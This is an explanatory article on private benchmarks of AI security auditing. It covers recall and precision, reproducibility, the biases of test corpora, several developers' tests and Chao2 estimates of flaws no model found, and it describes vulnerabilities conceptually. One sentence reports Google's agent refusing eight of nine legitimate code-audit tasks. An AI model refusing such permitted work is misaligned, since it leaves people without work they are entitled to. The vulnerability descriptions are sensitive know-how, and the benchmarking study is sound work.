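# Private benchmarks of AI security auditing and how reproducible their comparisons are

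## What a security-audit benchmark measures and why people keep their own

A security-audit benchmark measures how well large language models find and report security flaws in program code. The tester collects code with known flaws, has the model examine it without access to the list of flaws, and counts how many of them the model reports. Universities and companies publish such benchmarks. Some software developers build private benchmarks from bugs they know about, keeping the test cases, the answers, or both to themselves.

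Much of the recent testing follows from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Under the name Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. More than 99% of these flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic withheld the details, and few people outside the company could use the model. But outsiders could test whether models already on sale would find the few flaws that Anthropic had described. *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities* recounts that AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding flaws, replied the same day that smaller and cheaper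 models already had much of this ability. One developer collected nine of the flaws and ran a series of models once on each for *Will It Mythos?*, a post on the blog *I've done some things*.

### Finding, confirming and exploiting a flaw

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of software or hardware. One of Anthropic's examples went unnoticed for 17 years in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. FreeBSD can share files over a network, and the code that checks who is asking copies part of each incoming message into a space of 128 bytes. A fixed header takes up the first 32 bytes, which leaves 96, but the code accepts up to 400. An attacker can therefore send 304 bytes more than will fit. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which in this case is enough to take over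 the machine.

This flaw has the label CVE-2026-4747. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns each number to one specific vulnerability, so that people know they are discussing the same one. A patch is a change to the software that corrects the problem, though the glossary entry *patching* from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers changes that add features. Patches are useful to people who build benchmarks because the version of the code from just before the patch still contains the flaw, and the lines that the patch changed show where it is.

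A security audit means reading code to find flaws an attacker could use, without being told where they are. Confirming is a separate task in which someone points to a function or describes a suspected flaw, and the auditor decides whether the flaw is real. Exploiting means turning a known flaw into an attack that gains something, such as control of the machine.

Finding a flaw is much harder for a model than confirming one. Semgrep, in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), called discovery "orders of magnitude harder than verification" and tested five models, eight times each, on two of the Mythos flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, in all eight attempts when it was given the whole file. When it was given only the faulty function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time, and all three once. Semgrep noted that AISLE's prompts had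 described the flaw precisely, so AISLE's result is evidence about confirming flaws. Semgrep sells code scanners, and its advice to narrow the code down with conventional tools before asking a model suits that business. But it published the outcome of every attempt, and those outcomes clearly show the gap. *Will It Mythos?* relied on the same gap in choosing its bugs, including each one only after a strong model had recognised it when pointed straight at it. Models that weren't told where to look then did worse than the developer had expected.

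Exploiting a flaw also has stages. A proof-of-concept is an input that triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this shows a bug is reachable, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it. They describe ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives the model both the vulnerable program and the patch, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw. All the models could trigger the flaws they were given. In the benchmark's standard harness (the software around a model that gives it code, tools, instructions and limits), only Mythos Preview managed to run code of its own choosing, which it did on 21 of 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself and passed the transcripts to the academics who created the benchmark for checking.

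A high score on a test like that is weak evidence of auditing ability, and for a while there was little other evidence. The research group Epoch AI gathered the published scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, some of them companies' internal tests, and found that most measured the ability to exploit flaws. Its report *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had much room to improve. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but it could not tell how large the practical advance in finding them was, because companies had also begun to spend far more on the search.

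### One run from start to finish

David and Gervais (2026), of University College London, describe their procedure in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* in enough detail to follow. They chose six flaws that Anthropic had described or that they could link to Mythos with high confidence, and took the source code as it stood before each patch. This collection of code and known flaws is the corpus. They used the patches to write an answer key that gives each flaw's cause, how an attacker triggers it and the damage that follows. The list of flaws that a tester accepts as really present is the ground truth, and the model never sees it.

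The model then received the file containing the flaw, or two files for FreeBSD. The OpenBSD file runs to 4,461 lines. The instructions left out the CVE number, the text of any security notice and every date or name that might give the answer away, and the model had no internet access. It could list, search and read files, within a limit of 30 tool calls and 15 minutes. At the end it could submit one report giving the flaw's location, cause, trigger and impact. In a second call, the model tried to confirm or reject the report.

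In the last step, David and Gervais compared the reports with the answer key by hand. Their matching rule, which decides whether a report describes a known vulnerability, required all four elements to be right. They ran every model three times on every flaw. GPT-5.5, with its effort setting (how much a model reasons before it answers) at "xhigh", matched in 5 of 18 attempts, including all three on the FreeBSD flaw and two of three on a flaw in the video software FFmpeg. In another attempt, it reported a flaw from the list that was in the same file but belonged to a different task. David and Gervais did not count that as a pass, though another tester might have.

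Such a run measures a configuration, which is one model with one harness, prompt, effort setting and provider. Changing any of these can change the score.

Handing over the right file also makes the task easier than a full audit. *Will It Mythos?* does the same and does not count it as a hint, because auditors normally go through a project file by file. They do work that way, but a real audit also takes the model through hundreds of files without flaws, where it can raise false alarms and run up costs. A test that opens only the flawed files measures neither. In Anthropic's own search, for example, the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, while the whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues say the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight.

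### Recall and precision

Suppose a piece of code contains 10 known vulnerabilities, and a model submits 8 reports, 4 of which correctly describe different vulnerabilities among those 10. Recall is the share of the known vulnerabilities that the model found, so here it is 4 of 10, or 40%. Precision is the share of its reports that describe real vulnerabilities, which is 4 of 8, or 50%. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. A model can reach 100% recall by flagging every function, or 100% precision by reporting only one obvious vulnerability.

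Some testers report the miss rate instead, which is one minus recall. XBOW (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known flaws in its private test, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Their recall was therefore 60%, 82% and 90%, although XBOW's agents had to exploit the flaws as well as identify them.

The four reports that matched nothing need a second look. If one of them describes a real flaw that nobody had listed, precision rises to 5 of 8, or 62.5%, while recall stays at 40%, because recall counts only the flaws on the list. The cloud company Vercel scores this way in Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, a test with 50 files and 231 findings that people had judged beforehand. A judge model, meaning an AI model that decides whether a report is correct, rules on anything outside those 231. Vercel then combines precision (P) and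 recall (R) into one number:

Score = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

The invented model above, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 40%, would score 41.7. With the two figures swapped, it would score 47.6. Vercel's formula gives recall more weight because a missed flaw stays unfixed, whereas a false alarm leaves the code no less secure than before. That is true, but somebody has to read every false alarm. Epoch AI thought that a good part of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from producing fewer false alarms.

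### Why testers keep their own

Public answers end up in training data. A model trained on a description of a flaw can report it from memory, which was a large part of why Carlini and colleagues switched from known bugs to undiscovered ones. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that sells security audits, raised the same objection to EVMBench, a public test of 120 flaws taken mostly from audits published in 2024 and 2025. It argued that the leading models' training data ran to mid-2025 or later and so probably included the reports. Switching off web access during the test does not remove what a model learned in training. Withholding the test cases is an old remedy with official precedent. NIST withholds the data for its new AI testing programme for this reason, though the programme's first tasks concern images.

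Public tests may also look nothing like the code a developer has to protect. In explaining why they tested their own scanner on real projects, Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, point out that the Juliet Test Suite, a standard collection of more than 80,000 artificial cases, includes the type of flaw in its file names. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, find that several newer benchmarks built from real flaws supply error traces or descriptions that an auditor would not have and that can name the faulty function. The kind of flaw also matters, since someone who maintains a web shop has less use for a test of memory errors in operating systems than for a test of whether one user can open another's records by changing an identifier in the request. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 configurations on recall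 for that web flaw, though the comparison is rough because Semgrep scored Mythos with a judge model and the others by fixed rules, and included its own product.

People also keep their own benchmarks because they can test new models quickly. XBOW published its figures for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. A developer deciding whether to switch models cannot wait for a university to build a harder test, but can run a corpus that is already on disk the same afternoon. When Claude 3.7 was current, the security start-up ZeroPath was already trying nearly every major new model on its internal benchmarks as it came out. Large companies use internal benchmarks too. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Cisco built one for its own security models in July 2026 because it had no better way to measure them.

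### Three questions about repeating a result

For these reasons, a private test is useful to its owner. Whether anyone else should rely on its scores depends on three separate questions, and people tend to use the word "reproducible" for all of them.

Repeatability is whether the same tester gets the same result again with the same configuration and corpus. GPT-5.5 found the FFmpeg flaw in two of David and Gervais's three attempts, so a tester who ran it once could have recorded a failure.

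A result is reproducible if another tester can reach it by following the description. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year. ACM's current *Artifact Review and Badging* calls a result "reproduced" if it was obtained again with the original author's materials, and "replicated" if it was obtained with materials made independently. The owner of a private benchmark withholds some of the original materials, so an outsider has to work from the written description and build substitutes for whatever is missing.

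The ranking may still not hold on other code. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The wider accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample, so a clear difference between two models on the benchmark may not be clear across that population.

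Semgrep's whole-file attempts show that a model ranking can be repeatable on one flaw and still not hold on another. On the OpenBSD flaw, the open model Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the faulty function in all eight attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus mentioned it in seven of eight and Qwen in one. Nearly all of these mentions came after a different, wrong finding, so neither model did well. A developer whose private test held only the OpenBSD flaw would have ranked Qwen first, and could have rerun the test many times without finding a reason to doubt that ranking.

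## Four tests run by individual developers

A test built on one flaw can still show how reliably a model finds that flaw, if the tester runs it often enough. Sean Heelan described such a test in May 2025 in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He gave each of three models 100 attempts to find a flaw he had found himself. The models are long out of date, but his account shows clearly how much the score depended on the code and prompt he chose.

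### One flaw, 100 runs

Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. He used the flaws he had already found there as a quick test of the model. His post covers only one of those flaws, CVE-2025-37778, because that one led to a new discovery. He left o3's results on the others for a later post.

The flaw is a use-after-free, where a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. When a client opens a session, ksmbd can verify the client's identity through Kerberos, a common login system. If the session is already valid, the code first frees the record describing the user and relies on the Kerberos check to supply a new one. An attacker can make the check finish without supplying one, and other parts of ksmbd will still try to use the freed record. To spot this, a model has to follow several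 functions and track the session's state. Heelan considered the flaw challenging but not extremely so, and thought he could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan's models had no tools and could not open files. Each received about 3,300 lines of code in a single prompt. Heelan wanted a selection that an automated tool could also have made, so he took the function that handles session requests and everything it calls, down to three levels, and added the code that receives requests and closes connections. But he chose three levels because that was the minimum depth that included all the code the flaw depends on, and an automated tool would have had no basis for stopping there unless the flaw was already known.

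In the prompt, Heelan also explained what ksmbd does and told the models to look for use-after-free flaws. Because the models were given both the type of flaw and all the code needed to find it, the task was much easier than a security audit. Heelan also urged them to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He had not tested whether that wording helped, and compared it to "saying a prayer".

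Even so, o3 found the flaw in only 8 of its 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan called o3 a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, though with counts this small, chance could account for some of the gap.

In 66 of the 100 runs, o3 concluded that the code had no bug. Heelan also counted 28 false positives, which together with the 8 finds makes 102 outcomes. He doesn't explain the extra two, but he describes the 28 as "reports" and the rest as runs, so one or two runs may have produced more than one report. The discrepancy hardly affects o3's precision, which was 22% (8 correct reports out of the 36 that this breakdown implies).

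Heelan then gave o3 the code for every type of request at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the Kerberos flaw in only one run. Among the other reports, Heelan found a flaw he had not known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899. When a client logs off, ksmbd frees the user's record. The SMB protocol lets two connections share a session, so the second connection may still be using that record when the first one logs off. A tester who checked the reports only against the Kerberos flaw would have counted this finding as a false alarm.

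Heelan also learned from the new report that his fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He had proposed clearing the pointer to the user's record immediately after freeing it. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another connection can use the record in the short time between the freeing and the clearing. When he went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw, he saw that o3 had recommended the same inadequate fix in some and explained in others why it would fail. He counted both kinds of report equally in his total of 8 finds.

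One reader objected that the new flaw was closely related to the one Heelan had been testing for, so it was not surprising that o3 produced it. Heelan replied that using a model is like fuzzing, where a tester feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps the few that break it. He argued that if the output can be checked, it doesn't matter if 99% of it is nonsense. He put the signal-to-noise ratio in the larger experiment at about 1 to 50, but still thought people in his field should start building tools around o3. That is a reasonable view for someone hunting bugs, but with so much noise, a few attempts with each model provide very little evidence for choosing between them.

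Heelan published the code and prompts, so others can try to repeat the test, though their input may differ slightly from his. He had deleted the file of code he gave the models and had to regenerate it for the post. He believed the new file was effectively identical but did not rerun the experiment on it.

### Nine flaws, one run each

Heelan would most likely have recorded three failures if he had run each model once. Joe Cooper, who writes the blog *I've done some things*, ran each model only once, but on nine flaws. He had earlier built a tool called Nelson to look for bugs in his own projects, and had noticed surprising differences in how well models did. For *Will It Mythos?*, published on 30 May 2026, he had Claude write most of a benchmark using parts of Nelson.

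Cooper took the nine bugs from Anthropic's list of Mythos finds and used the version of the code from just before each one was fixed. That choice favours Mythos, because it had already found all nine. He never had access to Mythos, so he could not run it under the same conditions as the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the checking that each bug was recognisable, and Cooper spot-checked its work. He published the details of all nine bugs, so the benchmark is private only in the loose sense that one person built it for his own use.

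Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment, with a full copy of the project's source code. Cooper told the model which file to audit but not what might be wrong with it. The model could also read and search the rest of the project, which mattered because understanding the hardest bugs requires knowing how several files fit together. He had removed the version history, where a model could have found the fix, but he left the network connected, so a model could have looked up a bug's published description. Cooper saw no sign of that, and he believed all nine bugs had become public after the models' training data ended.

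Most of the models ran in a simple harness that Cooper wrote, but the Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because his subscription made that much cheaper than paying for each request. Cooper had first tried every model in a full agent as well. None did better there, a couple did worse, and all cost more. He therefore thought the difference in harness was harmless, but conceded that the data were limited. Google's agent refused eight of the nine tasks, so he paid to use the Gemini models directly.

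Opus was also the judge model. Reports that identified the right location but misdescribed the problem went into a separate column for partial finds.

The best models found fewer than half the bugs. In the score table as readers of *I've done some things* quoted it, five models tied on 4 of 9:

- GPT-5.5
- Claude Opus 4.8
- Gemini 3.5 Flash
- DeepSeek V4
- MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi

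Cooper pointed out that DeepSeek and MiMo had matched GPT-5.5 and Opus at roughly a tenth of the price. DeepSeek was also the fastest of the five, averaging 91 seconds a case, followed by Opus at 137 seconds.

GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first, above these five models, with a detection rate of 50%. It had solved two of four cases when it reached Cooper's limit of $100 per model. Cooper sorted the table by percentage, so 2 of 4 ranked above 4 of 9. The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also benefited from cases they had not completed. Cooper explained all this next to the table, but readers still complained about the order, and one calculated that sorting by the lower confidence limit would put GPT-5.5 Pro below the five models that solved 4 of 9.

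Cooper later estimated that running GPT-5.5 Pro on the remaining five cases would have cost about another $125, while GPT-5.5 had completed all nine for around $10. He saw no point in paying more because he thought nobody would spend over $20 a file to audit a project with hundreds of files. Still, one of GPT-5.5 Pro's two finds was a bug that, by his account, no other model had found. It may be better than the models it was ranked against, but four cases are too few to tell.

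On 7 June, Cooper added Gemma 4, a family of small Google models that people can run on their own computers. The version that uses only part of its network at a time found 4 of the 9 bugs, with no false reports, but it got extra tries because the server software kept crashing. The table shows 3 of 7 because two cases never finished properly. The model found the fourth bug, a hard one that only Opus had found until then, while Cooper was changing the server's settings to get those two cases to work. He suspected that other models would also do better with a few extra tries.

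Cooper then began deliberately giving models several attempts. In a discussion of the post, he said the larger version of Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, consistently found the same four bugs and occasionally found two others. Opus had marked some of Gemma's descriptions as identifying the wrong bug, but Cooper disagreed because a developer following them would have made the same repair. This made it the best model he had results for, though he noted that the big commercial models had not had the same chance. The larger Gemma had ranked below the smaller one in the original table but did much better than it in the repeat runs.

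Cooper also ran Qwen 3.6 27B repeatedly on part of the corpus to see whether compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer makes it worse at finding bugs. He saw no clear difference between the most compressed version and the full one.

Cooper originally asked whether Mythos could do something that other models could not. The most direct evidence would be the number of bugs that no other model found, but that number is uncertain. Cooper put it at three after the Gemma runs. A reader who went through the full results counted two, because Gemma, MiMo and Gemini 3.5 Flash had found seven of the bugs between them. Neither count measures how many bugs a model would miss if it had as many attempts as Anthropic gave Mythos, and Cooper did not know what tools Mythos had used. He answered his question with "a resounding, 'Maybe.'" He had warned that the data were sparse and that his test was "not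 proof of anything".

### Flaws that outsiders cannot look up

Cooper had to trust that models with network access had not searched for the answers. Noah Lebovic avoided that problem in a test he ran in April 2026 by basing each of its ten scenarios on a vulnerability he had found but not published. As a result, other people cannot check whether the flaws are real or how hard they are.

Maxim Saplin also used code that outsiders cannot inspect. It came from an unnamed working product with more than 2,000 files and about 350,000 lines of code, and he was interested in one serious vulnerability in it. EPAM's *AI security benchmark 2026* describes the test and its results. EPAM sells software development and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI agents are ready for this work.

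The vulnerability developed gradually. The product's internal services used a secret key to identify themselves to one another. At first the key gave access to very little, but developers found more uses for it, and it ended up in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Anyone could copy it from there and send it to the company's servers, which would treat them as a trusted internal service. To understand the flaw, a model had to look at different parts of the project and connect the key in the browser code with the requests that used it and the server code that trusted anyone who had it.

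Saplin ran 15 models in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, all on the same vulnerable version of the code. He ran twelve models once and three models three times, for a total of 21 runs. He gave parallel runs separate copies of the project and forbade the agents to read chat logs or each other's reports. He left the agents to decide where in the project to look, whereas Cooper named a file.

EPAM calls the prompt generic, but it listed "API key handling" and "browser/client-exposed secrets" among the areas to focus on, which comes close to describing the flaw. Every model had the same prompt, so this hint needn't favour any of them, but it does make the test weaker evidence that agents can find such a flaw unaided.

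Eleven of the 15 models made the whole connection, but only seven of those consistently presented the flaw as the main problem. The other four played it down or ranked it below advice that would apply to almost any web application.

In all three of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 described the exposed key correctly but put something else at the top of its report. The first run led with a missing check on a secret when the program starts, the second with unencrypted traffic between internal services, and the third with default settings stored with the code. Saplin accepted that these were real weaknesses, but they were much less urgent than a key that let strangers pose as a trusted service. A team that started at the top of the list would have worked on a less urgent problem first.

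The two cheaper OpenAI models that Saplin ran three times did better. GPT-5.4 mini put the exposed key first in every run, and GPT-5 mini did so in two. In its other run, GPT-5 mini also rated the key critical but listed it after the default settings.

Longer reports were not necessarily better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the longest, with 804 lines and 47 findings, 11 of them labelled critical. It found the exposed key but treated it more as a secrets cleanup task. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the best report in about 448 lines, and GPT-5.5 scored almost as well with about 239.

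It makes sense to count a buried find separately from a miss, as Saplin did, but there is little reason to rank it lower. EPAM argues that a buried find is worse, because a miss at least makes it plain that the model failed. The failure is plain to a tester who knows what the report should contain, but in a real audit nobody knows. A report that omits the worst flaw can then look as thorough as one that lists it tenth, and a patient reader can still find the flaw in the second.

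He also gave each report an overall score, which combined marks for things such as evidence, the likely damage, the proposed repair and whether the model had judged severity sensibly. EPAM publishes the marks but does not say who awarded them or whether a model helped. Opus 4.7 came first with 94%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 93%, and GPT-4.1 came last with 21%.

The overall scores don't show the failure that Saplin thought most important. Haiku received 68% even though it never gave the flaw prominence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% despite understating the consequences, while GPT-5.2-Codex, which put the flaw first, scored 78%. EPAM cautions that a report that gets the main issue wrong is not safe to act on, whatever its total score.

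The small gaps near the top of the table also deserve little weight, because most of the leading models ran only once and scores can vary between runs. Haiku's scores ranged from 55% to 70% over three runs, and GPT-5 mini's from 73% to 80%. Price was a poor guide to performance. GPT-5.4 mini scored 86% and cost $0.75 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes). Opus 4.7, 4.6 and 4.5 all cost $5 and scored 94%, 70% and 52%.

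Saplin called the work a small case study and warned against reading it as a ranking of security models. The reports contained other useful findings, including gaps in access control and logs that recorded too much. The overall score gave some credit for these, but Saplin had no complete list of the product's flaws, so the test cannot measure what share each model found.

| Test | Size | Source of the flaws | Main limit on the result |
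|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan, May 2025 | 1 flaw, 100 runs per model | His own audit of ksmbd | Prompt named the type of flaw, and he chose the code to fit it |
| Lebovic, April 2026 | 10 scenarios | His own unpublished finds | Outsiders cannot check the flaws |
| Cooper, May 2026 | 9 flaws, one run per model on each at first | Anthropic's list of Mythos finds | Single runs, with extra attempts for Gemma 4 |
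| Saplin, 2026 | 1 flaw, one or three runs per model | A working product he does not name | One flaw, and a prompt that hinted at it |

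## Choosing the vulnerabilities and counting what is there to find

The vulnerabilities in a benchmark's corpus usually come from the tester's own discoveries, published CVEs, planted flaws, or the results of an earlier scan. Each source includes some kinds of flaw and leaves out others, so the choice of source affects the scores.

### Where test bugs come from

Testers know their own discoveries well and can keep them unpublished, as Lebovic did. But those discoveries reflect the kinds of flaws each tester is good at finding. Heelan's all came from one component of the Linux kernel. XBOW (2026) builds its internal benchmark from open-source projects in which it had already found a flaw, and freezes each project at the vulnerable version. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) acknowledges that every flaw in XBOW's web cases is discoverable from the code alone because of how XBOW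 collected them. The cases include no weaknesses that come from configuration, deployment choices or combining components that are safe separately, though he points out that many weaknesses in live systems do.

Published CVEs are easier to collect in large numbers. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, describes ZeroPath's test of Opus 4.6 on 435 vulnerable C functions from PrimeVul, an academic dataset. The model found the published flaw in 25.1% to 28.5% of them, depending on the prompt and tools. Walker considers this better than at least some human review, because reviewers had let all 435 flaws through into widely used software. That comparison is unfair to the reviewers because the dataset contains only flaws they missed, so they score zero however many others they caught.

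A CVE also has to be a flaw that a person or tool noticed and could demonstrate, and a crash is the easiest demonstration. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A tester who accepts only flaws confirmed by a crash will therefore collect very few logic bugs. Such a tester would have excluded Saplin's exposed key, because the product kept working normally while every visitor's browser downloaded the key.

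A tester who plants flaws knows that at least those flaws are present. XBOW publishes a set of 104 small web applications built for this purpose, separate from its internal benchmark. The security company Keygraph found that these applications contained hints, such as descriptive variable names and comments in the code. Appen, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, used 41 of the applications in its own benchmark. In *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*, Sinanan-Singh (2026) checked whether the hints mattered for one type of flaw. Four of the ten examples had unusually explicit signals in the code, but the models did about as well on the other six, which is mildly reassuring, though ten examples is a small sample.

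A tester could also raise or lower models' scores by changing the mix of flaws. The 21 models Appen tested found, on average, 87% of the passwords and keys written directly into the code, but only 18% of the flaws in how applications manage login sessions.

The fourth source, an earlier scan, can supply far more candidates than anyone has time to check. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic's scan of 281 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by 22 May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and judged 1,726 of them real. Only 88 findings had become published security advisories, fewer than one in 250 of the candidates. If a developer builds a test from the published findings, it will contain flaws that were reviewed early and that maintainers dealt with quickly, which may not be typical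 of the rest.

### Full marks by construction

Suppose a program contains 20 flaws. Models A and B each find 10 of them, a recall of 50%, but they have only 4 finds in common. If the tester builds the corpus from A's finds, A has a recall of 100% and B has 40%. If the tester uses B's finds instead, the scores are reversed. Neither corpus contains the 4 flaws that both models missed.

Cooper's nine bugs, the six that David and Gervais used and the two in Semgrep's test all came from Mythos in this way. These tests can show whether another model finds a bug that Mythos found, but not that Mythos is better, because they leave out any bug that Mythos missed and another model would have caught. Mythos's full marks also don't reflect how it would do in a normal attempt. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs, and Mythos might well fail if a tester gave it one run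 on the same file.

Cooper applied a second filter, keeping only bugs that Claude Opus could understand when pointed to them. This excluded any bug that another model could understand but Opus could not, which may have slightly helped the Claude models.

Comparisons among the other models are safer, but a corpus of Mythos finds still favours models that search in a similar way. Including flaws found by several people and tools reduces this problem but does not remove it, because flaws that none of them could find are still missing.

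### Why real code has no complete list

Recall measures only the share of known vulnerabilities that a model finds. A developer would rather know the share of all vulnerabilities it finds, but measuring that requires a complete list, which nobody has for real software. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws, a few of which had gone unnoticed for decades, in some of the most thoroughly tested open-source projects.

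The developer who writes as pancake had a similar experience with radare2, a tool of more than a million lines of code for analysing compiled programs. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts that he had early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security teams, and fixed all the bugs from it early in the year. In October he signed radare2 up for Anthropic's free scanning service, and two weeks later he received 372 reports from Mythos, with crash logs and steps for reproducing each problem. He could test every one and spotted no false positives. Some of these flaws may have been in code added since the earlier scan, and he gives Anthropic's harness a lot of the credit. Still, a tester who had treated the Daybreak list as complete would probably have undercounted the flaws by hundreds.

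More searching doesn't necessarily bring a list of vulnerabilities close to complete. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 cooperating agents work on 15 open-source projects. The agents kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, but new finds should have become rarer if few vulnerabilities remained.

An incomplete list of flaws also makes precision hard to measure. Walker gave Opus 4.6 the patched version of each function, and it reported flaws in between 37% and 52% of them, depending on the prompt. The patch had removed the published flaw, but a patched function can contain others, so Walker couldn't say how many of the reports were false. With some prompts, Opus reported a flaw that was only in the patched version for about a quarter of the functions. Some of these reports were probably false, since it is hard to believe that a quarter of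 security fixes introduce a new vulnerability.

One way to get a longer list is to run a conventional scanner and treat its output as the ground truth. The scanner then has perfect recall by construction, and a model scores well by agreeing with it. A model that finds a real flaw the scanner missed gets no credit and may lose precision. Snyk used the findings of a scanner it sells as its reference list, so the 81% it reports the best model found measures agreement with Snyk's product. One model also reported what was probably a real flaw missing from the scanner's results.

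Expert reviewers can produce a better list. At Appen, two people examined each application separately, and a third checked their findings and settled disagreements. They found 141 flaws in 41 applications. Sinanan-Singh accepts that a report outside the list may still describe a real vulnerability that all three missed. The applications were also small and built for testing, and reviewing a large product this way would take much longer.

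### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Researchers can estimate how incomplete a list of vulnerabilities is from how much different searchers' findings overlap. If three models search the same code and keep reporting the same flaws, there may not be many left, but if their reports hardly overlap, there are probably a lot more.

Echo, a company that sells hardened open-source software, ran such a comparison in November 2026. Its press release, reprinted as IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), covers Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. All three searched the same three open-source projects with the same harness. They produced 446 raw findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains that Echo then removed repeated reports, false positives,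 documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach. That left 121 distinct potential issues:

- one model reported 100 of them
- two models reported 20
- all three models reported 1

Before the filtering, all three had agreed on eight findings.

Two models missed the same flaw in one of the projects, a JavaScript package, for different reasons. The flaw meant that adding a malformed 512-byte input to an archive could crash the whole service. In *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), Echo researcher Yuval Saggie says that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but checked it for another kind of attack. Only Mythos reported the flaw.

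Echo sells a service that runs several models on the same code, so it benefits commercially from a low overlap. Each model ran only once per project. Two runs of the same model can produce different lists, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if the models were identical.

Other comparisons have also found limited overlap, but they are no more conclusive. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl sorted four models' findings on two applications into 53 categories, and only two categories included findings from all four. However, one of the models examined only one application, and the counts include unvalidated findings.

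Echo did not estimate how many flaws all three models had missed, but its counts are enough to attempt it. Ecologists have the same problem when they use a few surveys to estimate how many species live in an area. One of their formulas is Chao2, named after the statistician Anne Chao:

Estimated total = D + ((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

Here D is the number of distinct flaws found, m is the number of searches, Q₁ is the number of flaws that turned up in exactly one search, and Q₂ is the number that turned up in exactly two. If each model counts as one search, Echo's figures give:

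121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288

By this estimate, about 167 flaws escaped all three models.

An example shows why the formula works. If the code contained 288 flaws and each model had a one-in-six chance of finding any given flaw, then on average about 100 flaws would be found once, 20 twice and 1.3 three times, which almost exactly matches Echo's results. The remaining 167 would not be found at all. Each model would find about 48 flaws, which is also the average in Echo's data. That is roughly 40% of the 121 on the list, but only 17% of the estimated total, so a recall score based on the list would make the models look more than twice as thorough as they were.

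The estimate depends on several assumptions, and Echo's test does not meet all of them.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that one model finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that another will find it. Real flaws differ in difficulty, and models tend to find the same easy ones, which makes the estimate lower than the true total. This is why statisticians treat Chao2 as a lower bound. But the estimate can also be too high if the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, because their findings will then overlap less than those of independent searches, and the formula will overestimate the number of undiscovered flaws.

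Someone also has to recognise when two models have described the same flaw. Each missed duplicate adds two flaws to the single-model count and removes one from the two-model count, and both errors raise the estimate. In a test described in *AI Experiment Notes*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, one of three models had a higher count partly because it had split similar problems into separate findings. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two of Google's bug-finding systems, one based on a language model and the other on fuzzing. Bug tracker records showed an overlap of 25%, but he thought this method tended to underestimate overlap, and dedicated experiments put it at about 60%.

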